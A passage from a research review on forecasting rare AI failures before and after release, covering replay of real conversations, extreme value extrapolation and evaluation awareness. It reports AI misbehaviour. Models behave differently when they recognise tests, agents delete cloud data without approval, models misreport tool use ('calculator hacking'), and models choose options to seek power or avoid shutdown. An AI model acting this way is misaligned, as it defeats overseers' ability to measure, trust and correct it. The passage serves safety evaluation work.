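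Other experiments show that the effect is hard to predict. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) changed models' awareness of tests by steering, which means adding a pattern to a network's internal activity to push its behaviour in some direction. This changed safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied from model to model. Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) found that models that learn about evaluations during training may act more safely without mentioning a test, so a tester who searches their written reasoning for the word "evaluation" would miss the effect.

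To study models that recognise a test without saying so, researchers trained one to add type hints, which are optional notes in Python code, when it believes it is being tested and to leave them out when it believes it is in real use. The hints show which situation the model believes it is in, even when its reasoning doesn't mention this. Steering the model towards believing it was in real use made it add fewer hints. This shows that steering can work when researchers know which behaviour to look for, but they have no such sign to check when a model's behaviour changes in an unknown way.

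Awareness can make a harsher test look safer than a milder one. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of ordinary situations when it thinks they are real, and in 1% when it suspects a test. A stronger stress doubles both rates. If the model recognises 20% of mild tests, the tester measures

0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.2%

If it recognises 90% of the harsh ones, the tester measures

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%

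The acceleration factor appears to be about 0.5, although the stress doubled the chance of failure in every situation. A tester who had the two percentages above would probably conclude that the model performs well under pressure. Heat can similarly hide a drug's harmful breakdown product.

A model that thinks it is being tested isn't always more careful. In the four cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the open internet. If Claude believed what it was told, it may have attacked real systems that it would otherwise have left alone. A forecast that assumes models behave better during tests, and adds a margin for this, would be adjusted in the wrong direction here.

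The problem of models recognising tests is probably growing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's published account of Claude Mythos 5.2. Investigators with access to the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of automated behaviour tests, and a judge scored each one. In 43% of the transcripts, the evidence linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. The score covers any substantive choice, so it doesn't mean that the model would have misbehaved in 43% of cases. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size or even the direction of the effect on behaviour.

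After a thousand tests without a failure, leaving out the 43% in which awareness of being tested shaped a choice would raise the upper bound on the failure rate from about 3 in 1,000 to about 5 in 1,000. That loss would be small if awareness occurred at random, but a model is likely to recognise the most extreme tests most often. The remaining tests would then be the mild ones, and the tester would have little evidence about the situations the stress tests were meant to cover.

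### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers also use such tests to argue that a model has no dangerous tendencies. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) distinguishes between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment, where misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It argues that severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to be present without the company knowing. The company's assessment of the models' behaviour is one of several grounds for this claim.

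In the sum over kinds of input, a pervasive fault raises f for most kinds, so a team that tests a few dozen kinds should find it, unless the model recognises the tests. A context-dependent fault raises f for only a few kinds, and the team has to test one of them to find it. Anthropic acknowledges in its list of limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes, and that some context-dependent faults may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

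Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

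The review was relatively brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues kept their conclusions. Their judgement implies that a model could do well in the tests and still have a fault that the tests didn't trigger or that the model concealed. It also implies that the reassurance lasts only until a more capable model arrives, because it depends on the current model's limited capability.

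In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, though it found some of the supporting claims weak. METR was more confident because the model was already in public use, where it received the real mix of requests, including kinds that no tester had thought to try.

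## Replaying real conversations to predict failure rates

A developer has to decide whether to release a model before the public has used it. The best available guide to what people will ask it is what they asked the previous model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, therefore take conversations that users had with earlier models and have OpenAI's new models write the next answer.

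### How replay works

The researchers first draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to and including the drawn message and delete the rest. They call the part they keep the prefix. The new model then answers the drawn message in a setting as close as possible to the real service. Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 for a soup recipe, received one, and then asked for half the quantities. If that second request were drawn, GPT-5.4 would see both requests and GPT-5.2's recipe, and would write only the next answer.

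An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking. The researchers then settle on a grading prompt for each kind, and a grader model uses these prompts to grade every answer. The share of answers it flags is the forecast. After the release, the grader applies the same prompts to real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

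Replaying real conversations tests a model under conditions close to normal use, like testing a cream's shelf life by keeping jars at room temperature. Replay is much quicker than the cream test because a computer can work through weeks of conversations without waiting for users to type them. It assumes that people will ask the new model much the same things as the old one, and that the test setting works like the real service. Unlike an accelerated test, it needs no acceleration factor and doesn't assume that harsh conditions leave the dominant failure mechanism unchanged.

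Replay also stops after one answer, so the user never reacts to it. A model that draws people into increasingly strange conversations could look normal in this test. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

### The trial on GPT-5 models

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The models were all "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were forbidden content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a tool call.

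The sample left out business accounts, coding agents, conversations with attached files and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve models. The forecasts therefore apply to ordinary chat.

The researchers registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They therefore made their main forecasts after the release but before seeing the results. They made the forecasts for earlier models in hindsight.

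### Replay against difficult prompts

OpenAI already had an accelerated test for forbidden content, a set of real prompts on which earlier models had failed. On the harassment prompts, GPT-5.1 gave an unsafe answer 29.4% of the time. In real use it did so in about 70 of every 100,000 answers, so the acceleration factor was about 420. The same calculation gives about 750 for GPT-5 and 330 for GPT-5.4. For sexual content, the factor ranged from 44 to 125 across the four models. These factors vary between models and are far above the 10 that Evans thought reasonable for hardware.

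Williams and colleagues first compared how well the two methods forecast whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common. In 13 cases the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold between one model and the next. Replay got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the six cases the difficult prompts missed concerned extremism, where no model failed on any prompt, so the test could not forecast a direction. Without the extremism cases, replay was right in 9 of 10 and the difficult prompts in 7 of 10, a much smaller lead.

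Neither method did much better than chance on smaller changes. Replay was right in 8 of the other 14 cases and the difficult prompts in 9, while random guessing would get about 7. A developer can't tell before release which rates will change a lot, so the 92% overstates the reliability of any single forecast.

To forecast the rate itself from the difficult prompts, the researchers fitted a line for each kind of misbehaviour, much as a chemist fits an Arrhenius line:

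log q = α log x + β

Here x is the failure rate on the difficult prompts and q is the rate in real use. The values of α and β come from the three earlier models. The table compares the resulting forecasts for GPT-5.4 with those from replay, for some of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. All rates are per 100,000 answers.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | Forecast from replay | Forecast from difficult prompts | GPT-5.4, real rate |
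|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 53.9 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 18.6 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 23.7 | 15.9 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | none | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | none | 206.8 |
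| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | none | 35.2 |

Replay gave a better estimate than the accelerated test for 6 of the 9 kinds of misbehaviour that the difficult prompts cover. The accelerated test was off by the largest factor on extremism, but its error on non-violent wrongdoing is easier to explain. GPT-5.4 passed every difficult prompt of that kind, so the line predicted a rate close to zero, but the real rate was 16 times as high as predicted. Developers may have fixed the cases they knew about and left others that the prompts didn't cover.

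The evidence that replay estimates rates better is modest. A statistical test gave p = 0.047, but the researchers had corrected a mistake in the rival forecast after seeing the outcomes, and they don't treat the result as confirmatory. In the forecasts of 6 March, the only ones they made before the release, replay was also more accurate on average than the difficult prompts, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13).

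### Replay against assuming no change

A developer could simply assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. Replay did not beat this assumption overall. Its predictions were closer to the actual rate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse. The published rates give a median error of about 1.5-fold for both methods on GPT-5.4.

That average depends heavily on a few common misbehaviours, because the score measures how surprising the real counts would be if the forecast were right. Replay did very well on lying about tools, where the rate tripled, and badly on fabricated facts, where the rate hardly changed. If fabricated facts were excluded, replay would have had the better average.

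Replay is most useful when failure rates have changed substantially. Its predictions were closer to the real rate than the no-change assumption for 8 of the 11 kinds of failure whose real rate changed at least 1.5-fold, but for only 3 of the other 9. Williams and colleagues attribute this partly to a fixed bias in the simulation, which matters most when the true change is small.

The reported correlation between forecast and real rates is 0.91 (on logarithmic scales) over 60 forecasts for three models. This is less impressive than it sounds, because common misbehaviours tend to stay common. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for replay forecasts and 0.87 for forecasts that assume no change.

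The largest error concerned calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so replay predicted a steep drop, but the rate tripled. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

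### Errors from the test setting and from changed traffic

A replay forecast can be wrong because the test setting differs from the real service, or because users have started asking for different things. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 was in use and then had it replay its own conversations. If r(5.4→5.2) is the failure rate when GPT-5.4 answers prefixes from GPT-5.2's conversations, r(5.4→5.4) is the rate on prefixes from its own, and r(5.4) is the real rate, then

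forecast ÷ real rate = [r(5.4→5.2) ÷ r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) ÷ r(5.4)]

The first bracket is the error from changed traffic, since only the prefixes differ. The second is the error from the test setting, since the model and the source of the prefixes are the same. The two errors can cancel, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that both are small.

The test setting caused most of the largest errors. If it had matched the live service perfectly, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold, so the setting must account for at least an eightfold error in the calculator-hacking forecast. A cosmetics maker would have a similar problem if it tested products in a room-temperature cabinet much drier than its customers' bathrooms. The researchers suspect that the main cause was software that generated answers differently from the live service, and they have since changed it.

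A developer can measure this error before a release by having the old model replay its own conversations. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5 while preparing GPT-5.6's system card, the safety report published with the model. The median error was 1.2-fold for forbidden content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI then compared the two models' simulated rates, so that any bias affecting both equally would cancel. Formulators similarly heat a new product beside an old one whose shelf life is known.

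Checking forecasts after release has proved harder than making them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) called the method experimental and warned of sometimes significant biases. By July the company had changed its simulation so much that it could not fairly check the GPT-5.5 forecasts against real use. It had forecast harassment in about 56 of every 100,000 answers for GPT-5.5 in April, but only 8.6 for GPT-5.6 in July, although the simulations showed no significant difference in harassment between the two models. Most of the apparent drop must therefore come from changes in the measurement, so a forecast rate means little unless readers know which grader and software produced it.

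### Traffic that changes from week to week

Failure rates also change while a model is deployed. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of the median kind of misbehaviour varied more within one model's deployment than from one model to the next, but the kinds that varied most changed more between models. Some of the variation within a deployment may come from OpenAI's adjustments, such as new standing instructions to the model, rather than from users.

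The researchers based their forecast for GPT-5.4 on conversations from December and January, and checked it against conversations from 12 to 26 March. They had chosen a long window to cover seasonal changes in use, but later thought the most recent conversations might have been better. Even very recent conversations can't include requests that depend on a feature the new model will introduce. The changes between GPT-5 models are small, so they are a weak test of this problem.

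### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside auditors don't have OpenAI's conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of volunteers' chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but would often mislead someone choosing between them.

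Auditors usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which several of the graders for dishonesty use. Without the reasoning, the average error for these misbehaviours on WildChat was 3.1-fold instead of 2.5-fold, a difference that could be due to chance. WildChat may also suit OpenAI's models better than others, because its users were talking to earlier versions of ChatGPT.

### Whether the model recognises the test

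Replay has a clearer advantage over ordinary tests in avoiding evaluation awareness. OpenAI notes that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 produce answers in ordinary tests, in replay and in real use. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 then read each transcript and judged whether it came from a test.

| Source of the transcripts | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
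|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

A model is scheming when it covertly pursues its own aims, and reward hacking when it earns a good score without doing the task as intended. Williams and colleagues tried six groups of ordinary tests, and the copy recognised 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group as tests. It relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py. The real conversations that it mistook for tests mostly came from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

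Recognising a test when asked does not mean that a model thinks about it unprompted. The copy identified nearly all the mathematics transcripts as tests, but the model's own reasoning in them rarely discussed oversight. In the scheming tests, where a change of behaviour would matter most, the model's reasoning often discussed oversight unprompted.

This comparison tested GPT-5.2 on its own conversations. In a real forecast, a different model would have written the earlier answers, and the new model might notice that they don't sound like its own. The near-equal rates for real and replayed conversations don't rule this out.

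### Simulated tools for coding agents

Replay is harder for agents because their next step depends on files, websites and other systems that have changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model invent plausible tool outputs.

The researchers tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to GPT-5.4, with GPT-5.5 taking the next turn. A judge, also based on GPT-5.4, saw a real and a simulated version and had to pick the real one. At first, it mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code as it had been at the time, a database of past tool replies and read-only access to network services. This raised the judge's error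 rate to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

A different judge may notice differences that this one missed. When OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, both to take the next turn and to judge, the simulated version won 42% of the time. This figure isn't strictly comparable with the earlier one because the model under test had also changed.

Real use has supported at least one forecast made with the simulated tools. Before staff used GPT-5.6 Sol widely, replay suggested that it would take serious unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI's monitoring of staff use then found increases similar to those predicted. For the next generation, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay of more than 54,000 staff coding tasks, in which Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6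 Sol. OpenAI cautions that its staff use the models differently from customers.

### Simulated customers

A company with a new kind of agent may have few suitable conversations to replay. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests customer-service agents with simulated customers and tools. Each simulated customer has a persona and a goal and responds to the agent, so the test covers whole conversations, which replaying a single answer cannot do.

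The researchers compared simulated and real failure scores for four versions of an agent that handled card deliveries. The simulation ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the middle two, and the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.74. This is weak evidence because, with only four versions, unrelated scores would show a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about a quarter of the time.

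The simulated customers also wrote more than real customers do. In 89% of real conversations, the customer wrote 50 words or fewer in total, compared with 22.4% of simulated ones. An agent that fails when customers give too little information might therefore do better in the simulation than in deployment.

Nubank uses the simulation to choose candidates for live trials, not to forecast exact rates. In one trial, an agent improved with the simulation's help had a 4.9 percentage point higher share of customers who finished without asking for a person than its predecessor did. The trial confirmed that the new agent was better than the old one, but it couldn't show whether Nubank was right to reject the other candidates based on the simulation, because customers never used them.

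### The detection floor

Replay can find only failures common enough to appear in the sample. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the lowest rate these experiments could detect at about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure with exactly that rate has a 37% chance of never appearing in 200,000 independent answers. It would occur about 5,000 times a day in a service with a billion daily messages.

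If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, replaying a million conversations has a 90% chance of missing it. A replay with no such failures would show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3 in a million, which is 30 times the true rate.

The lowest detectable rate is higher for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has yet described. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would recognise any new kind that appeared at least ten times. For them to be confident of seeing a kind ten times in 700,000 real conversations, it had to appear 20 times on average, or about once in 35,000 conversations. They found no new kind above that rate for GPT-5.4. The only evidence that the audit is this sensitive is that it would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but calculator hacking was a fairly common failure.

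OpenAI therefore uses replay to supplement red-teaming, not replace it. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could oversample conversations likely to cause failures and then correct for the bias. This would still miss failures that depend on a tool the old model lacked, if nothing in the old conversations would lead the new model to use it.

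## Extrapolating from thousands of queries to millions

Replay can't measure a failure that never appears in its sample. Jones and colleagues try to forecast such failures from test queries that all received safe answers. Their forecasts are for a larger number of queries under the same conditions.

Extrapolation can work because queries that received safe answers may still differ widely in their elicitation probability, the chance that a query produces an unsafe answer. It may be one in a billion for one query and one in fifty for another. Testers who can measure this probability know how close each query came to failing, and may be able to use the near misses in a small test to estimate the highest elicitation probability in a large deployment. The estimate relies on extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the highest flood in a thousand years from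 a few decades of river levels.

### Three measures of risk

Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries of a deployment. It corresponds roughly to the most effective jailbreak that anyone will try. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad answer when the model answers each query once:

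1 − (1 − p<sub>1</sub>)(1 − p<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − p<sub>n</sub>)

This is the earlier formula for the chance of a failure in n tasks, except that each query has its own probability p. All three quantities depend mainly on the few highest values of p, so the method forecasts those.

### Deriving the forecast

The method first converts each query's elicitation probability p into a score, using natural logarithms:

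ψ = −log(−log p)

The score ψ increases with p and has no upper limit, so a line drawn through the scores can continue indefinitely without implying a probability above 1.

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. The method assumes that among the highest scores the logarithm of this share falls along a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. The tester estimates a and b by fitting the line to the ten highest scores in the test. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest score is roughly the score that 1 in 1,000 queries would reach, and the tenth highest is roughly the score that 1 in 100 would reach.

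To forecast the 1-in-n query, set the share equal to 1 ÷ n. The left side becomes −log n, and solving for the score gives

ψ<sub>n</sub> = −(log n + b) ÷ a

Reversing the first step turns the score back into a probability:

p<sub>n</sub> = exp(−exp(−ψ<sub>n</sub>))

Jones and colleagues print the score formula with a minus sign before b, which appears to be a mistake. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives it with a plus sign.

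The formulas imply that −log p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the 1-in-100 query in a test has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the 1-in-1,000 query has 10⁻⁴. The values of −log p are 13.8 and 9.2, so the factor is two-thirds. Two more steps give 6.1 for the 1-in-10,000 query and 4.1 for the 1-in-100,000 query, so the forecast probability for the latter is exp(−4.1), or about 1.7%. With the misprinted sign, the forecast would have been 99.6%.

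The same line gives the other two quantities. About one query in 2.6 million would have an elicitation probability above 10%. In a deployment of 100,000 queries, the chance of at least one bad answer would be about 12%, seven times the forecast for the worst single query.

### Why the line might be straight

Extreme value theory gives some support for the straight line. As a sample grows, the highest values from a very wide range of distributions follow one of three patterns. In the Gumbel pattern, the logarithm of the share above a given value falls in a straight line, while in the other two it curves. Jones and colleagues expect the Gumbel pattern partly by analogy with training, where a model's error falls as a power of the computation used. Searching more queries for the worst one is also a kind of optimisation, so they suggest that it may follow a similar law. The analogy is a reason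 to try the line, but experiments are needed to test whether it fits.

### Tests on dangerous requests

For the main experiment, a version of Claude trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 topics involving dangerous chemicals or biological agents. The experiment tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model behind each, all now several generations old. Jones and colleagues computed the probability that a model would answer each query with one fixed sentence containing a key fact. Computing this probability takes a single pass through the model, even when it is far too small to measure by sampling.

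They then made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with results from separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They used a log-normal method as a baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores in the test instead of a line to the ten highest. The table gives the average errors as factors, so an error of 10 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low. It includes the tests on misaligned choices described below.

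| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests, worst-query risk | 47 | 235 |
| Dangerous requests, behaviour frequency | 6 | 4,500 |
| Dangerous requests, aggregate risk | 19 | 330 |
| Misaligned choices, worst-query risk | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Misaligned choices, behaviour frequency | 11 | 12,500 |

The line is more accurate than the bell curve every time, but its average error is large, at 47-fold. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of at least 2,500 on average. For the jump from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even an error of a large factor could be small in absolute terms.

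More test data improved the line's predictions but barely improved the bell curve's. For behaviour frequency, the bell curve's error even grew as the test went from 100 queries to 1,000. The bell curve is fitted to every score, so it mostly describes ordinary queries, and the extra data add more of those.

The direction of the error matters too, because an underestimate may lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The line underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. An unbiased method would underestimate it half the time, so the line tends to overestimate the risk.

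The probability of a fixed sentence is a crude measure of the risk of a harmful answer, since a model can state the same fact in many other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues therefore sampled 100 or 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term. Their forecasts of worst-query risk were off by a factor of 1.5 on average, compared with about 3 when they assumed that deployment would contain nothing worse than the test. When no test query produced the key term more than half the time but some deployment query did, the forecast predicted this in 75% of cases.

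### Tests on misaligned choices

In the second set of experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions without any hostile prompting. In each question, one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Jones and colleagues varied the system prompt, a developer's standing instructions to the model. They generated about 100,000 of these for assistants in 21 fields, such as sales and medicine, and measured how likely the model was to choose the misaligned option under each one.

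The forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. The advantage was smaller on the questions where a developer would most need a forecast, those where no system prompt in the test had made the misaligned option the more likely one. The errors there were 0.14 and 0.18. When the researchers averaged the results over groups of ten questions, the two methods did about equally well. A model's choice between two printed options may also be weak evidence of what it would do as an agent.

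### Why the forecasts run high

Schwarzer and Niekum show that part of the pessimism comes from the fitting procedure and would occur with any model. The tester treats the highest of 1,000 scores as the 1-in-1,000 query, but by chance it may really be a 1-in-300 or a 1-in-5,000 query. On average, these errors make the fitted line rise too fast with n. In one of their set-ups, with ten points from a test of 44 queries and a deployment of 891, the average forecast would be right for a deployment 2.7 times as large, even if the true tail were perfectly straight.

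A correction can remove this bias, but the forecast still depends on luck. In the worked example, doubling the probability of the 1-in-1,000 query raises the forecast for the 1-in-100,000 query from 0.017 to 0.039, and halving it lowers the forecast to 0.006. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces these swings, but they still cover only about a tenfold range in rarity.

Schwarzer and Niekum argue against relying on a forecast's pessimistic bias as a safety margin, because the size of the bias depends on the test, the deployment and the shape of the tail. They would rather make the forecast accurate and let the developer add a margin deliberately.

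### How far the tests reach

Jones and colleagues tested deployments at most three orders of magnitude larger than the evaluation, while going from a thousand queries to a billion is a jump of six orders of magnitude. They expect the method to work for larger deployments, since this only requires extending a line somewhat further on a logarithmic plot, but testing that would require scoring millions or billions of queries.

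These forecasts also assume that traffic won't change, which is a strong assumption when attackers adapt. Even rewording a request with no intent to trick the model can change the risk. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had Grok-3 reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each without trying to trick the model. For one request, the probability that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was about 5 in a trillion with the original wording and 1.5 in 1,000 with the worst rewording. If users start phrasing a request differently, a forecast based on the old phrasing may be far too low.

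Schwarzer and Niekum directly tested a change in traffic using a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, instructed never to reveal a password. They based their forecasts on the mildest family of prompts and checked them against other families. The forecasts were too low in 67 of 70 cases, and their average squared error was more than four times as large as when the prompts used for forecasting and checking had the same mix.

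### A second kind of query

Jones and colleagues compare their method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and using the pattern to predict the temperature further down. The comparison also shows how extrapolation can fail, though they may not have intended it to. In summer, many lakes have a warm upper layer, below which the temperature drops sharply within a few metres. Someone who took readings only in the upper layer would see no sign of that drop.

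Queries can have layers too, even when the traffic never changes. In an invented example, nearly all queries are ordinary, but one in 10,000 is written in a cipher, which the model handles less safely. Among the ordinary queries, the top hundredth have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁹ and the top thousandth at least 10⁻⁸. Among the cipher queries, the top tenth have a probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and the top hundredth at least 10⁻⁴. Both kinds follow straight lines, but the risk rises much faster for the cipher queries.

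A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing no cipher queries at all. The tester then fits a line to ordinary queries alone:

| Rarity of the query | Forecast | True probability | True ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 9.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.4 |
| 1 in a million | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 42 |
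| 1 in 10 million | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.2 × 10⁻³ | 210 |

The two kinds are equally common among the worst queries at about the 1-in-33,000 level, and cipher queries dominate at rarer levels. This is the same crossover as in the face cream example, with rarity in place of heat. A small sample misses the kind of query that matters in a large deployment. The dominant mechanism changed between the test and the deployment even though the tester never made the conditions harsher.

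The ten points also lie on a straight line, so they show no sign of the problem. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that a more flexible curve wouldn't help, because it would still contain no information about the missing kind of query. A larger test would help, because a million queries would include about 100 in cipher, and most of the ten highest scores would come from them. A tester who already suspects that ciphers are a problem can also test them separately and combine the forecasts, as engineers do with failures of different types.

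Jones and colleagues' experiments were unlikely to reveal this problem. For each topic, one model wrote all 100,000 queries from the same instructions, so the queries were probably much more alike than real users' messages.

### Forecasts on real prompts

Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on 85,601 real prompts marked as toxic in the moderation data of WildChat, a public collection of chats. They tested eleven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. Each forecast used 44 prompts. For every model, the forecast was too low for at least one deployment size. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst, the median shortfall ranged from 5-fold for Gemma 3 1B to 246-fold for Gemma 3 27B. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder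 to forecast.

These are the worst results over several deployment sizes, and 44 prompts is a very small test. Larger tests gave more mixed results. For a similar measure on Qwen3-0.6B, forecasts for a deployment ten times the size of the test were too low on average when based on 1,000 prompts, and too high when based on 5,000 or 25,000. With 5,000 prompts, forecasts of reply length and of a classifier's toxicity rating were also too high. Both measures seem to approach a ceiling that the line doesn't account for. Developers therefore can't assume that the method will err on the safe side just because it did in the original experiments.

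Working with open models, Angell and colleagues used harm estimates for 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to closely predict the worst-query risk among the other 70%. But the unseen set was only 2.3 times as large as the tested one, and a random split would put rewordings of nearly every request in both sets, so the result provides little evidence about extrapolating a thousandfold.

### Is the pattern in the model or in the prompts?

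Pernice and Aranguri raise another objection in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*. Each point on the line is a different prompt, so the straight line may reflect the dataset's mix of harmless and dangerous prompts more than the model's behavior in any given situation.

When models attempt many tasks repeatedly, the overall success rate often follows a power law, even though the chance of failing every attempt at any single task falls exponentially with the number of attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) traces the power law to the spread of success probabilities across tasks, which includes many very small ones. The same model could therefore produce a different curve on a different set of tasks.

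The forecast is still useful to a developer, because the mix of prompts is part of what determines risk in deployment. But it is specific to the combination of model and query stream, so a slope measured on one company's customers may be wrong for another's.

### Practical uses

Forecasts can guide red-teaming even when they are imprecise. Jones and colleagues considered a tester who could afford either many attack prompts from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. Choosing by forecast was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was more often better. When the options differed by more than a factor of 100, choosing by forecast was right 79% of the time.

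They also propose using the method after release. A developer could track the highest elicitation probability in live traffic and forecast how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk. This would reduce the problem of changing traffic, since the fitted line would be updated as new queries arrive.

Measuring the probabilities still takes a lot of computation when no single sentence can represent the failure. Angell and colleagues and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) both suggest that direct estimates of tiny probabilities, which the next section covers, could provide better inputs to the extrapolation. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) made direct estimates for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, but the failure they measured was excessively long answers to artificial prompts.

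### Training a model to be predictable

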